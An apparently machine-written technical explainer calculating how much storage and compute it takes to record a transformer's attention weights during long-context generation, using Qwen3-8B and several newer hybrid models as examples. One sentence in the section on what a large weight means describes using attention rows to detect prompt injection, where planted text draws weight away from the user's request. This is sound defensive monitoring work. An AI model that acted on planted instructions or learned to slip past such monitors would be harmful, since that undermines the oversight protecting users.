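# The storage and compute cost of recording attention weights during long-context generation

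## What attention weights are and when a model computes them

A transformer, the type of neural network behind most current large language models, reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces new text one token at a time. Predicting the next token usually takes information from several places in the text, which the model gathers through an operation called attention. For each token, the model computes a weighted average over that token and the ones before it, and the weights in that average are the attention weights. Each weight is between 0 and 1 and gives the share of the average that comes from one token. Researchers often save these weights to study which parts of a document a model drew on.

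Storing all of a transformer's attention weights is easy for a paragraph of text but not for a long document, because the model repeats its weighted averaging of tokens in many places at once, and each repetition has a weight for every pair of tokens. *Stream* (Rosser, Redondo García et al., 2025) estimates that holding all the weights for 100,000 tokens takes terabytes of memory.

### The formula, on four tokens

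The model represents each token as a vector, a list of numbers, which its layers update one after another. Each layer contains several attention heads, which do the same calculation in parallel with different learned parameters. Each head multiplies a token's vector by three matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query of one token and the key of another determine the weight between them. The values hold the content that the head averages using these weights.

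Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, a survey, give the standard formula. For token i and a token j at or before it, in a head whose queries and keys have d entries, it comes to four steps:

score: s_ij = q_i·k_j / √d

log-sum-exp of row i: LSE_i = log( exp(s_i1) + exp(s_i2) + … + exp(s_ii) )

weight: a_ij = exp(q_i·k_j / √d − LSE_i)

output: o_i = a_i1 v_1 + a_i2 v_2 + … + a_ii v_i

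The weight is the ordinary softmax, because subtracting LSE_i, the logarithm of the denominator, inside the exponential is the same as dividing by the denominator outside it. LSE_i is a single number for the whole row, and with it one can compute any weight in the row from that weight's score alone.

In this example, one head with d = 4 processes the four tokens "The door is open". The keys are (2, 0, 0, 0), (0, 2, 0, 0), (0, 0, 2, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 2), and the queries are (1, 3, 0, 2), (2, 1, 3, 0), (1, 2, 0, 2) and (1, 0, 2, 1). The score of a query on token j is the query's j-th entry, because dividing by √d = 2 cancels the 2 in the key.

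| Row of | Scores | LSE | Weight on "The" | on "door" | on "is" | on "open" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1.000 | 1.00 | | | |
| door | 2, 1 | 2.313 | 0.73 | 0.27 | | |
| is | 1, 2, 0 | 2.408 | 0.24 | 0.67 | 0.09 | |
| open | 1, 0, 2, 1 | 2.627 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The exponentials of the scores in the last row are 2.718, 1, 7.389 and 2.718. Their sum is 13.826, and the logarithm of that sum is 2.627. The weight on "is" is therefore exp(2 − 2.627) = 0.53.

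The causal mask leaves the corner empty. The query of "door" would score 3 on "is", more than on either token it can use, but the model sets the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which makes their weights zero. During training the model learns to predict each token from those before it, and without the mask it could read that token directly. Four tokens therefore have ten weights instead of sixteen. The weights of a longer text also form a triangle, in which each line has one more weight than the line above. Each line is an attention row, and its weights sum to 1.

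### What a large weight means

People log these rows for several reasons. Rosser and colleagues hid a fact in long filler text and traced, layer by layer, how it reached the output. They also searched reasoning traces, the step-by-step working that some models write before an answer, for passages that receive unusually high weight from later text. People also use the rows to detect prompt injection, in which somebody plants instructions in a document that a model will read. A shift of weight from the user's request to the planted text is a warning sign.

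A weight alone does not show that a token caused the output. It multiplies a value vector, so a large weight on a small vector adds little, and later layers may cancel what it adds. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, tested this for the first token in the text, which tends to receive the most weight. They removed single heads from Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-3-4B and measured accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Removing the heads that gave the first token the most weight changed accuracy little. Removing heads that gave it little weight had more varied effects and occasionally lowered accuracy.

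Nearly every log shows heavy attention to the first token. A row has to sum to 1, so a head whose query matches no key well must still put its weight somewhere, and in most trained models much of it goes to the first token, whatever that token is. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) reports that Xiao and colleagues named this an attention sink. It also cites a measurement by Qiu and colleagues in which a 15-billion-parameter model gave 46.7% of its attention to the first token on average over all layers, and 83% in one layer.

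Most of the explanation is in the top row of the table above, where the first token can attend only to itself, with weight 1.00. Its attention output is therefore a single value vector, while every later token gets a blend. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that within two layers, the model amplifies this unmixed signal into a very large vector that points in nearly the same direction for any input, and that heads in later layers can reliably match it.

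Many models put a special start token in front of every text, and how much the first position's high weight depends on that token varies by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Peng and colleagues found that 94% of heads gave the first position a weight above 0.3 with the start token and 89% without it, and the difference disappeared from the third layer on. In Mistral-7B, the share fell from 87% to 2%, which they attribute to training with a sliding window that moves past the start token. Their test sequences had at most 64 tokens. Sok and colleagues report that heads that focus on the first token keep doing so as the context grows, but they tested only up to 4,096 tokens.

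Sinks make a log harder to interpret because the model depends on these tokens but takes almost no content from them. Xiao and colleagues showed that deleting the first few tokens from memory can make a model collapse in the middle of a long text. When Rosser and colleagues ranked the parts of reasoning traces by the weight each part received, the problem statement at the start and the answer at the end ranked highest. They attributed the problem statement's rank to the sink and the answer's rank to the closeness of neighbouring tokens.

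### Prefill, decoding and the KV cache

A model computes attention rows in two phases. During prefill, it processes the prompt one layer at a time, computing the rows for all prompt tokens in parallel. During decoding, it generates the output one token at a time, and each new token adds one row to every head. The number of comparisons between queries and keys grows with the square of the prompt's length in prefill, and in proportion to the length of the text so far in each decoding step.

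The attention row that helps the model choose a token belongs to the token before it, because the new token does not exist yet when the model computes the row. The model therefore uses the last row of prefill to choose the first generated token, and anyone tracing a generated token to its sources has to look at the row above that token's own.

At each decoding step, the model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens. The software stores them in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. Prefill adds entries for the prompt's tokens, and each generated token adds another. The cache doesn't store queries because each query is used only in its own token's step, as Sebastian Raschka, who writes on machine learning, points out in his explanation of the cache. When generation ends, the keys are therefore still in memory but the queries are not, and computing attention scores for a log requires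 both.

The key-value cache gets large at long context, and most recent models shrink it with grouped-query attention, in which several query heads share one key-value head. This does not reduce the number of attention weights, because heads that share keys still have different queries, so each has its own rows of weights.

### The running example

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba's Qwen team, serves as the example throughout. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2025) lists 36 layers, each with 32 query heads and 8 key-value heads, so four query heads share each key-value head. Qwen's configuration file gives the head dimension, d = 128, and the number format, bfloat16, which takes 2 bytes per number. It also shows that no layer uses a sliding window, so every head in every layer can attend to the whole text. *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026) lists the same dimensions in its table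 of models and counts 73,728 cached numbers per token, which is 2 × 36 × 8 × 128.

The prompt is 120,000 tokens long, and the model generates 8,000 more. The total exceeds the native limit of 32,768 tokens given in Qwen's model card, so the example needs YaRN, a method that rescales the model's encoding of positions and extends the limit fourfold, to 131,072 tokens. YaRN is off in the published configuration, and turning it on changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights. Before taking the dot product, the model normalizes each query and key (QK-Norm) and then rotates each by an angle that depends on its token's position. The q_i and k_j in the formula are the vectors after both steps.

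With 36 layers of 32 query heads each, the model computes 1,152 attention rows for every token (arithmetic). Each row holds 120,001 weights for the first generated token and 128,000 for the last, so the last token has about 147 million weights in total (arithmetic).

Newer models often have fewer rows to record. Of the 27 model releases from 2026 whose design Tan and colleagues could classify, 17 are hybrids that combine different kinds of attention or memory. *Coordinated Mixed-Precision KV Cache Quantization for Efficient LLM-based Multi-agent Systems* (2026) reports that one such hybrid, Qwen3.8-27B, has 64 layers, of which only 16 use full attention. The other 48 compress earlier tokens into a running state of fixed size and have no row of softmax weights over those tokens. Recording attention weights for Qwen3-8B therefore takes a lot of storage and compute for a model of its size, though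 the amounts are simple to calculate.

### Where the weights sit, and why they usually do not

Such a system can store data in GPU memory, in host memory or on disk. GPU memory is next to the processor that runs the model. Host memory is the main memory of the computer that houses the GPU, and the two are usually connected by a link called PCI Express. The disk connects to the host through another such link or over a network. Each of the three has more space than the one before it but is slower. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu and colleagues, 2022) describes Nvidia's A100, a GPU with 40 to 80 GB of memory that it can read at 1.5 to 2.0 TB a second. The A100 also has 192 KB of on-chip working memory in each of its 108 processing units. This memory is about ten times faster than the GPU's main memory, but it is far too small to hold a long attention row for every head.

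Plain or "eager" attention carries out the attention formula one step at a time. It writes the full table of scores to GPU memory, reads it back to compute the weights, writes the weights to memory, and reads them again to compute the output. These memory transfers take longer than the arithmetic. Dao and colleagues timed the forward and backward passes of training on GPT-2 medium with 1,024-token sequences. The plain method moved 40.3 GB and took 41.7 milliseconds, while their fused kernel moved 4.4 GB and took 7.3 milliseconds, even though it did slightly more arithmetic.

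A fused attention kernel is a single GPU routine that computes the same output without building the table. It loads a block of queries and a block of keys and values into on-chip memory, computes the scores for that block, and keeps three running quantities for each row: the largest score so far, m; the sum ℓ of exp(score − m); and the unfinished output. When a new block contains a larger score, the kernel multiplies the old sum and the old output by exp(old m − new m) so that all terms use the same maximum. For example, the kernel might process the row for "open" in two blocks of two tokens. The first block has scores 1 and 0, so m = 1 and ℓ = 1 + 0.368 = 1.368. The second has scores 2 and 1, so m rises to 2, the old sum becomes 1.368 × 0.368 = 0.503, and the new terms bring ℓ to 0.503 + 1 + 0.368 = 1.871. After the last block, the kernel divides the output by ℓ. The result is exact apart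 from rounding, but each block's scores are lost when the next block overwrites them.

The kernel can keep one number from each row, the log-sum-exp. In the example, this is m + log ℓ = 2 + 0.627 = 2.627, as in the table. *FlashAttention-2* (Dao, 2023) saves this number for each row because training needs the weights a second time, and recomputing them is faster than fetching them from GPU memory. *Hardware-Aware FP4 FlashAttention-4* (2026) gives the same running maximum and sum for Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. A model that runs on such a kernel computes all its attention weights, up to a scaling factor, but never holds a complete table of them that could be copied, so recording them requires either a different routine or extra computation.

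## Calculating the size of a full record

A full record holds every attention row from every layer and head, so its size depends only on the number of rows, their lengths and the bytes used per weight. In the formulas, L is the number of layers, H the number of query heads in each layer, P the number of prompt tokens, G the number of generated tokens, T = P + G the total number of tokens, and b the bytes per weight.

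### Counting every weight

Because of the causal mask, the row of token i in one head has i weights. Over all T tokens, the head has

1 + 2 + … + T = T(T + 1)/2

weights. The shortest row and the longest together have T + 1 weights, and so do the second shortest and the second longest, which makes T/2 pairs of T + 1. For the four tokens of "The door is open" the formula gives 4 × 5/2 = 10, the number of filled cells in the table above. Every head in every layer has a triangle of the same size, so

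full record = L · H · b · T(T + 1)/2 bytes

With T = 128,000, one head of Qwen3-8B produces about 8.19 billion attention weights. The model's 1,152 heads (36 layers × 32 heads per layer) produce 9.44 trillion, which take 18.9 TB at 2 bytes per weight. A terabyte here is 10¹² bytes, so an operating system that counts in powers of two would show this as 17.2 TB.

That figure covers only the lower triangle. Plain attention code computes a square table for each head, with zeros in the masked positions. A program that saves these tables unchanged stores T² numbers per head instead of T(T + 1)/2, so the record in the example takes 37.7 TB, about half of it zeros (arithmetic).

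The formula doesn't include the number of parameters, so a small model can have as large a record as a much bigger one. *Qwen3 Technical Report* lists 36 layers and 32 query heads per layer for both Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so their records are the same size. The largest model in the family, Qwen3-235B-A22B, has 94 layers with 64 query heads each. It has about 29 times as many parameters as Qwen3-8B, but its record is only 5.2 times as large, which works out to 98.6 TB for the same text.

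The formula can also give the longest text whose full record fits in S bytes. Ignoring the + 1, which makes no practical difference at these lengths, that length in tokens is T = √(2S / (L · H · b)). For Qwen3-8B, a terabyte holds the full record of about 29,500 tokens. An 80 GB GPU could hold the record of about 8,300 tokens if it had nothing else in memory, not even the model. Because T grows with the square root of S, four times the space only doubles the length.

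### Keeping only the rows of generated tokens

Most of those 18.9 TB describe how prompt tokens attend to one another. Someone who wants to know which parts of a document the model used for its answer may only need the rows of the generated tokens. The first of these rows has P + 1 weights, the next P + 2, and the last P + G. Each of the G rows therefore has P weights on the prompt, and the remaining weights, on the generated tokens themselves, form a triangle of their own:

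generated-rows record = L · H · b · (G · P + G(G + 1)/2) bytes

In the example, each head has 8,000 × 120,000 = 960 million weights in the prompt part and 32 million in the triangle. Across all 1,152 heads, at 2 bytes per weight, the two parts take up 2.29 TB, about an eighth of the full record. The last generated token accounts for 128,000 × 1,152 × 2 bytes, or 295 MB, and the first for 276 MB.

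The record grows linearly with the prompt length P, which appears only in the product G · P, and quadratically with the output length. The table gives the record size for several prompt and output lengths, with the KV cache size for comparison. Rows that exceed Qwen3-8B's limit of 131,072 tokens describe a hypothetical model with the same dimensions.

| Prompt tokens | Generated tokens | Full record | Generated-rows record | KV cache |
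|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | 8,000 | 18.9 TB | 2.29 TB | 18.9 GB |
| 240,000 | 8,000 | 70.9 TB | 4.50 TB | 36.6 GB |
| 120,000 | 16,000 | 21.3 TB | 4.72 TB | 20.1 GB |
| 992,000 | 8,000 | 1,152 TB | 18.4 TB | 147 GB |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1.11 TB | 1.11 TB | 4.57 GB |

Doubling the prompt almost doubles the generated-rows record but multiplies the full record by 3.75. Doubling the output also roughly doubles the generated-rows record, because the G · P term dominates at these lengths. The squared term is larger only when the output is more than twice as long as the prompt.

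The last row of the table shows such a case, in which a reasoning model can get a question of 1,000 tokens and write 30,000 tokens of working. Nearly all the rows then belong to generated tokens, and leaving out the prompt's rows saves only about 0.1% of the full record (calculated). Recording only the generated rows therefore saves considerable space for questions about long documents but almost none for long chains of reasoning.

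Generation normally stops once the model has chosen the last token, without computing that token's own row. Since each row helps to choose the next token, a log of the rows that led to the output runs from the last prompt token to the second-to-last generated token. Starting and ending the record one row earlier in this way matters for matching rows to tokens, but it makes the record only 18 MB smaller (arithmetic), too little to affect how much storage is needed.

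### Comparison with the KV cache

The KV cache makes a useful yardstick because the model has to keep it in memory anyway, and anyone who serves models at long context already plans for its size. For a model with grouped-query attention, *Kwai Summary Attention Technical Report* (2026), which describes an attention design from the Chinese company Kuaishou, gives the number of cached values as twice the product of tokens, key-value heads and head dimension. The factor of two covers keys and values. Over all layers, this makes

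KV cache = 2 · L · H_kv · d · b · T bytes

which is 18.9 GB for the example (arithmetic). Dividing the full record by the cache, again without the + 1, gives

(L · H · b · T²/2) / (2 · L · H_kv · d · b · T) = H · T / (4 · H_kv · d)

In the ratio of the full record's size to the cache's, the number of layers cancels, and so does b if both use the same number format. For Qwen3-8B at 128,000 tokens, the ratio is 32 × 128,000 / (4 × 8 × 128) = 1,000. It is proportional to T and passes 1 at 128 tokens, so the full record is larger than the cache for any text longer than about a paragraph.

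Grouped-query attention raises this ratio because it shrinks the cache but not the record. If every query head in Qwen3-8B had its own keys and values, the cache would take 75.5 GB and the record would be 250 times its size (arithmetic). A serving setup that easily handles long texts because its cache is small may therefore lack much of the capacity needed to log their attention weights.

A single decoding step produces H · T attention weights per layer, while the cache holds 2 · H_kv · d · T numbers per layer. T cancels, so the ratio between them is the same at any context length. In Qwen3-8B, one step produces 1/64 as many weights as there are numbers in the cache. A log of the weights from 64 generated tokens is therefore about as large as the whole cache.

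When a model's keys and values have different dimensions, or its layers differ, *Positions Are Not Facts* sums H_kv · (d_K + d_V) over the layers, where d_K and d_V are the dimensions of a key and a value. In DeepSeek-V2-Lite, for example, d_K is 192 and d_V is 128. If S_KV is this sum, the ratio becomes L · H · T / (2 · S_KV), provided every layer attends to the whole text.

At one million tokens, the full record for a model with Qwen3-8B's dimensions would take 1,152 TB, 61 times as much as at 128,000 tokens. The cache would take 147 GB, 7.8 times as much as at 128,000 tokens, so the record would be about 7,800 times the size of the cache. For an 8,000-token answer, the generated-rows record would take 18.4 TB, about as much as the full record at 128,000 tokens. The last step alone would take 2.3 GB.

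### Layers with a sliding window

Most new open models do not use full attention in every layer, so the size of their record has to be added up layer by layer. If n(i) is the number of positions that token i attends to in a given layer, that layer contributes H · b · (n(1) + n(2) + … + n(T)) bytes. Only n(i) differs between kinds of layer.

| Kind of layer | Weights in row i | Weights per head over T tokens |
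|---|---|---|
| Full attention | i | T(T + 1)/2 |
| Sliding window of w tokens | i or w, whichever is smaller | w · T − w(w − 1)/2 |
| Selection of at most k tokens | i or k, whichever is smaller | k · T − k(k − 1)/2 |
| Full attention over entries that each stand for c tokens | about i/c | about T²/(2c) |
| Linear attention or state-space layer | 0 | 0 |

In a sliding-window layer, each token attends only to the w most recent tokens, including itself. *You Only Cache Once* (2024) defines the mask so that token i attends to token j when i − w < j ≤ i. The number of weights per row grows from 1 to w over the first w rows and stays at w after that. Adding these up gives the total in the table. If the prompt is longer than the window, every generated token's row has w weights.

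OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two open-weight models that alternate layers of full attention with layers limited to a 128-token window. The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, has 36 layers of 64 query heads, and 18 of those layers use full attention. These 18 layers have 18 × 64 = 1,152 heads, the same number as all of Qwen3-8B, so they also produce 18.9 TB for the example text. The 1,152 heads in the windowed layers add a calculated 38 GB, or 0.2%. The record would take 37.7 TB if all 36 layers used full attention, so the windows reduce it by about half.

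The key-value cache shrinks more than the full record does. The model has 8 key-value heads of dimension 64, so its cache takes 4.7 GB in the example, and the full record is 4,000 times as large (our calculation).

The heads in gpt-oss also have a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which OpenAI says lets a head attend to no tokens. The weights in a row then sum to less than 1. A log of complete rows needs no extra space for the missing share, which is 1 minus the sum, but a check that each row sums to 1 will fail for this model.

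How much the windowed layers add to the record depends on the width of the window. In a context of T tokens, a head with a window of w tokens has about 2w/T as many weights as a head with full attention. At 128,000 tokens, that is 0.2% for a window of 128 and 1.6% for a window of 1,024. *ArchSpace* (2026), which compares language model designs, describes OLMo3 as using three layers with a 4,096-token window followed by one full layer. By the same formula, each of those windowed layers has about 6% as many weights as a full layer at 128,000 tokens.

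Gemma 4 31B, a 2026 model from Google, uses full attention in only 10 of its 60 layers. The other 50 have a window of 1,024 tokens, and each layer has 32 query heads (*Storing the Gemma 4 K=V Cache Once*, 2026). The model's record for the example text takes 5.66 TB, including 0.42 TB for the windowed layers. If every layer used full attention, the record would take 31.5 TB (our calculation).

Developers could use an even higher proportion of windowed layers. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found that using up to seven windowed layers for every full one hardly affected perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. The purpose was to shrink the cache, but using more windowed layers also shrinks the record.

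### Hybrid models

Linear-attention and state-space layers have no attention rows to record, because they keep a fixed-size state instead of an entry for each token. For some of these layers, one can expand the calculation into a coefficient for each earlier token. However, the model never computes these coefficients, they are not shares that sum to 1, and a full table of them would be as large as an ordinary attention table.

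Qwen3.5-9B, the successor to Qwen3-8B, is nearly the same size, but its full record is only a ninth as large. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) lists it with 32 layers, 16 query heads and 4 key-value heads. According to *ArchSpace*, the Qwen3.5 design repeats three layers of Gated DeltaNet, a form of linear attention, followed by one layer of full attention. Only the 8 full-attention layers have rows to record, which gives 128 heads, compared with 1,152 in Qwen3-8B. The full record takes 2.10 TB and the generated-rows record takes 254 GB (arithmetic).

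Only a quarter of that model's layers use full attention, and each of those has half as many query heads as a layer of Qwen3-8B. The record's size still grows quadratically with T because those 8 layers attend to the whole text.

The table compares the four models on the running example's text (arithmetic). The cache size for Gemma 4 31B is calculated on the assumption that software stores keys and values separately. The cache size for Qwen3.5-9B excludes the fixed-size states and is calculated with an assumed head dimension of 256, which *ArchSpace* gives for the design.

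| Model | Full-attention heads | Windowed heads | Full record | Generated-rows record | Last step | KV cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1,152 | 0 | 18.9 TB | 2.29 TB | 295 MB | 18.9 GB |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,152 | 1,152 | 18.9 TB | 2.29 TB | 295 MB | 4.7 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 320 | 1,600 | 5.66 TB | 661 GB | 85 MB | 11.3 GB |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 128 | 0 | 2.10 TB | 254 GB | 33 MB | 4.2 GB |

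For a quick estimate, counting only the full-attention heads is usually enough. In these four models, the result is at most about 7% too low.

Large open models now vary widely in how many of their layers use full attention. Tan and colleagues compared eleven that ranked high on a public index in September 2026. K2-Horizon has full attention in every layer. MiMo-V2.6-Pro has it in 10 of 70 layers and sliding windows in the other 60, and MiniMax-M3 has 3 dense layers and 57 sparse ones. Several others have three linear-attention layers for every one that retrieves individual tokens. All eleven keep some path that retrieves explicit entries, so each has attention weights to record.

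### Layers that select or compress tokens

In a layer with built-in selection, a small additional component decides which earlier tokens each query may attend to, and the softmax covers only those. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report of an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, calls this component a lightning indexer. It has its own queries and keys, separate from those of the main attention. As *AttentionIndex* (2026) writes it, the score of an earlier token s for the current token t is

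I_ts = Σ_j w_tj · ReLU(q_tj · k_s)

where j runs over the indexer's heads, w_tj is a weight that depends on the current token, and ReLU replaces negative numbers by zero. The layer keeps the k tokens with the highest scores and ignores all others. A row then has at most k weights however long the text is, and this layer's part of the record grows only linearly with T.

Such a record must also list the positions of the selected tokens. A full row needs no list because each weight's place in the file identifies its token. According to *A Preliminary Study on the Promises and Challenges* (2025), a study of top-k attention, all heads in a layer of DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp share one selected set, so one list per layer is enough. With k = 512, 4 bytes per position and 32 heads, the list would take 2 KB per token per layer, compared with 32 KB for the weights. If every head selected its own tokens, the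 lists would take 64 KB, twice as much as the weights.

DeepSeek's next generation of models, V4, combines selection with compression. Its technical report (DeepSeek, 2026) describes two kinds of layer. Compressed sparse attention merges neighbouring tokens into single entries and then selects among those entries. Heavily compressed attention merges many more tokens into each entry and attends to all the entries. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) counts 21 layers in V4-Flash, the smaller of the two models, that select 512 entries and 20 that read a cache compressed 128 to 1. *StreamIndex* (2026) gives the compression in the selecting layers as 4 to 1.

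For the last token of the example, a head in a selecting layer would have 512 weights on compressed entries, and a head in a heavily compressed layer would have 128,000/128 = 1,000. One head from each of the 41 layers would give 30,752 weights in total, compared with 5.25 million under full attention, which is 171 times as many. At one million tokens, each head in a selecting layer would still have 512 weights, while each head in a heavily compressed layer would have about 7,800, and the heavily compressed layers would account for 94% of the total. These figures exclude the few recent, uncompressed tokens that the selecting layers also read. The full record still grows with the square of the context length because of the heavily compressed layers, though the coefficient for those layers is 128 times smaller than under full attention.

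This saving makes the record less detailed. Each weight on a compressed entry covers either 4 or 128 tokens, and a record of the weights can't show which of those tokens mattered. Kuaishou's design also loses this detail for earlier text. It keeps a window of ordinary tokens and adds one summary token for each earlier chunk, so a row has an exact weight for each token in the window but only one weight for each chunk before it.

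The weights also don't show why a token is missing. A token that the indexer rejected has no weight, so finding out how close it came to selection would require the indexer's scores. The indexer scores every available key before the layer discards most of them, so a log of the scores again grows quadratically with the length of the text. For V4-Flash and the example text, storing one 2-byte score per query and compressed key in 21 layers would take 86 GB. Storing the contributions of the indexer's 64 heads separately would take 64 times as much, or 5.5 TB (arithmetic).

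Computing these scores can exhaust GPU memory even when nothing is recorded. *StreamIndex* reports that, with V4-Flash's dimensions, every public implementation its authors knew of ran out of memory on a 140 GB GPU at 64,000 tokens or more, before selection had finished and attention had begun. With 65,536 queries, 16,384 compressed keys and 64 heads, the scores for one layer take 137 GB at 2 bytes each (arithmetic), which nearly fills the GPU. *StreamIndex* avoids the problem by scoring one tile of queries and keys at a time and merging the best entries from each, so the complete table is never built, as with a fused attention kernel.

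### Checking a published figure

Few papers state the size of a full record. *Stream*, by Rosser and colleagues, presents a method for finding the most important parts of attention tables without storing them whole, and it gives sizes for Gemma 3 4B. For 100,000 tokens at 2 bytes per number, it reports 20 GB for one head's attention table and 3.84 TB for all the tables in the model's 34 layers of 8 heads.

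The 20 GB figure is correct for a full square (100,000² × 2 bytes). But 34 layers of 8 heads make 272 patterns, which take 5.44 TB at 20 GB each. A total of 3.84 TB corresponds to 192 patterns, such as 24 layers of 8 heads, so the mistake is most likely in the number of layers.

Neither total allows for the causal mask. Without the empty upper triangle, each pattern takes 10 GB and the model 2.72 TB (arithmetic).

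The larger correction comes from the sliding windows. Google DeepMind describes Gemma 3 as five layers with a window of 1,024 tokens for every layer of full attention, starting with a windowed one. In a stack of 34 layers, the full ones are therefore the 6th, 12th, 18th, 24th and 30th. *AnchorKV* (2026), a paper on compressing the cache, also counts five. The record then has two parts (arithmetic):

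- 5 layers × 8 heads × 10 GB = 400 GB for full attention
- 29 layers × 8 heads × 0.204 GB = 47 GB for the windowed layers

The total is 447 GB, less than an eighth of the published figure. At the model's maximum context of 128,000 tokens, it works out to 716 GB, so a full record of Gemma 3 4B stays under a terabyte if it includes only the weights that the masks allow.

The higher figure, 5.44 TB, applies to a program that runs plain attention over the whole text and saves each table as it comes, because it also writes the zeros of the windowed layers. *Stream* claims that complete attention patterns take terabytes from about 100,000 tokens, and this also holds for models without windows. Qwen3-8B needs 11.5 TB at that length, even with the empty triangle of each table left out (arithmetic).

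## Reading the weights out and moving them to storage

The attention weights can exceed GPU memory before any of them reach a disk. During prefill, the square tables that eager attention writes for one layer of Qwen3-8B take 0.92 TB for the 120,000-token prompt, or 1.05 TB if all 128,000 tokens of the example go through the model at once (arithmetic). An A100 has at most 80 GB of memory.

Decoding needs far less memory because each step has only one query per head. *VFA* (2026), a paper on faster attention kernels, gives the table's memory as proportional to the number of queries times the number of keys. Near the end of the example, the 32 rows of one layer take 8.2 MB, and the rows of all 36 layers take 295 MB.

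### A fused kernel for the prompt, explicit weights for the output

Someone who needs only the generated-rows record can therefore leave the prompt to a fused kernel and compute explicit weights only during decoding:

1. Run every prompt token except the last through the model with a fused kernel. This fills the KV cache and produces no weights.
2. Switch the model to eager attention.
3. Feed in the last prompt token by itself and save its rows, which help to choose the first generated token.
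4. Feed in each generated token in turn. After each step, copy the new rows to host memory and free the GPU's copy.

The fused kernel stops one token before the end of the prompt because otherwise the rows of attention weights used to generate the first token would be lost. In Transformers, Hugging Face's library for running open models, the function `set_attn_implementation` can make the switch in step 2. According to *Attention backends*, a page of the library's documentation, it changes the attention routine without reloading the model. The cached keys and values stay usable because all the routines compute the same formula.

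The program can also record the prompt's rows if the model processes the prompt in pieces. With 512 tokens per piece, the last piece needs 3.9 GB per layer by calculation, which fits on a large GPU. The complete set of rows is still as large as before, so the program has to move each layer's table off the GPU before the model computes the next one.

Eager attention decodes slowly in models with grouped-query attention because common implementations first copy each key-value head once for every query head that shares it. In Qwen3-8B, at 128,000 tokens, these temporary copies take 2.1 GB per layer. Reading the cache, writing the copies and reading them back moves nine times as much data as reading the cache once (arithmetic).

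A second scoring pass avoids the copies. The fused kernel still computes the layer's output, and a separate routine multiplies the query by the cached keys again and turns each score s into a weight, exp(s − LSE), where LSE is the log-sum-exp of the row's scores. Many fused kernels can return the LSE along with the output. *Sparse Attention for Video Generation Acceleration via Growing Sparsity and Reduced Search* (2026), for example, reuses it to estimate which blocks of the attention table matter. If a kernel does not return the LSE, the routine can calculate it from the row's scores, which takes little compute for a single query.

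Recording the weights takes extra time because the GPU reads the keys a second time. At the end of the example, a decoding step reads about 16 GB of model parameters and 18.9 GB of cache. An A100 needs about 17.5 milliseconds for this at 2.0 TB/s, so it can generate at most about 57 tokens a second. The keys are half of the cache, and reading them again lowers the calculated limit to about 45. A modified kernel could avoid the second read by writing out the scores as it computes them, but somebody would have to write it and maintain it for each generation of GPU.

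In Transformers, a user can add the second pass as a custom attention function, which returns the layer's output and, optionally, the weights. Hugging Face warns that the user must also register a matching mask function. Otherwise the library passes no mask, and the function must apply the causal mask, padding and sliding windows itself. A decoding step for one unpadded sequence in Qwen3-8B needs no mask, since every cached token comes before the query. In a model with windowed layers, a missing mask could let a head attend to tokens outside its window, changing both the output and the log.

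### The output_attentions option

Transformers also has a built-in option, `output_attentions=True`. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, text generation with this option returns one entry per generated token, and each entry has one tensor (an array of numbers) per layer. The tensor's dimensions are batch, heads, query positions and key positions. The first entry comes from prefill and holds the prompt's square tables. Each later entry holds one row per head.

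The option works only with a routine that produces attention weights, which in practice means eager attention. If the model is set to a fused kernel and a user asks for the weights, some versions of the library fall back to eager attention and others stop with an error. The fallback is worse at long context because the program then tries to build the full tables of attention weights during prefill.

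It also keeps the tables of all layers until the end, which would take 33 TB for the example's prompt. A GPU with 60 GB of free memory can hold them only if the prompt is shorter than about 5,100 tokens (arithmetic).

Filling the cache with a fused kernel beforehand avoids the square tables, but the option still keeps every generated token's rows on the GPU until generation ends. After loading Qwen3-8B and the prompt's cache, an 80 GB GPU has about 46 GB left. Each step adds at least 276 MB, so memory runs out after about 165 of the 8,000 tokens (arithmetic). Step 4 of the procedure above therefore requires a hand-written loop that moves each token's rows off the GPU before computing the next token.

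Accumulating data on the GPU can exhaust its memory even when the data is much smaller than attention weights. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*, used the library's built-in options to save hidden states (the vectors that layers pass to one another) and logits (the model's scores for every possible next token). The program ran out of memory on an 80 GB H100 with a batch of 64 requests because it moved the data to the host only after the whole batch finished.

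Software for serving many users gives less access. vLLM, a widely used serving engine, has a built-in feature for saving hidden states, but not attention weights. Schmitt-Ulms, in *Extracting hidden states from vLLM*, explains that the feature saves hidden states for prompt tokens only, and that its first version makes the program wait for each write to disk. He treats data size as a main design difficulty, and gives a size of 268 MB for the hidden states of 8,000 tokens at four layers of Qwen3-8B. The attention weights of a single token at the end of the running example take more space than that.

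### From the GPU to the disk

Writing out the weights inside the GPU takes little time. Each decoding step already reads the whole cache, and the weights add only H / (2 · H_kv · d), or 1/64, to that traffic. An A100 writes the last step's 295 MB in about 0.15 milliseconds. In the full-attention layers of gpt-oss-120b, the share works out to 1/16 because that model has twice as many query heads and half the head dimension.

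The link out of the GPU has much less bandwidth. If the model generates 50 tokens a second, a little below the A100's limit, it produces a new set of rows every 20 milliseconds. For one sequence, the GPU sends 13.8 GB/s to the host at the start of the answer, rising to 14.7 GB/s at the end, 160 seconds later. The table shows how long each kind of link takes to transfer the last step's weights. The rates are nominal maximums in one direction, and real transfers are somewhat slower.

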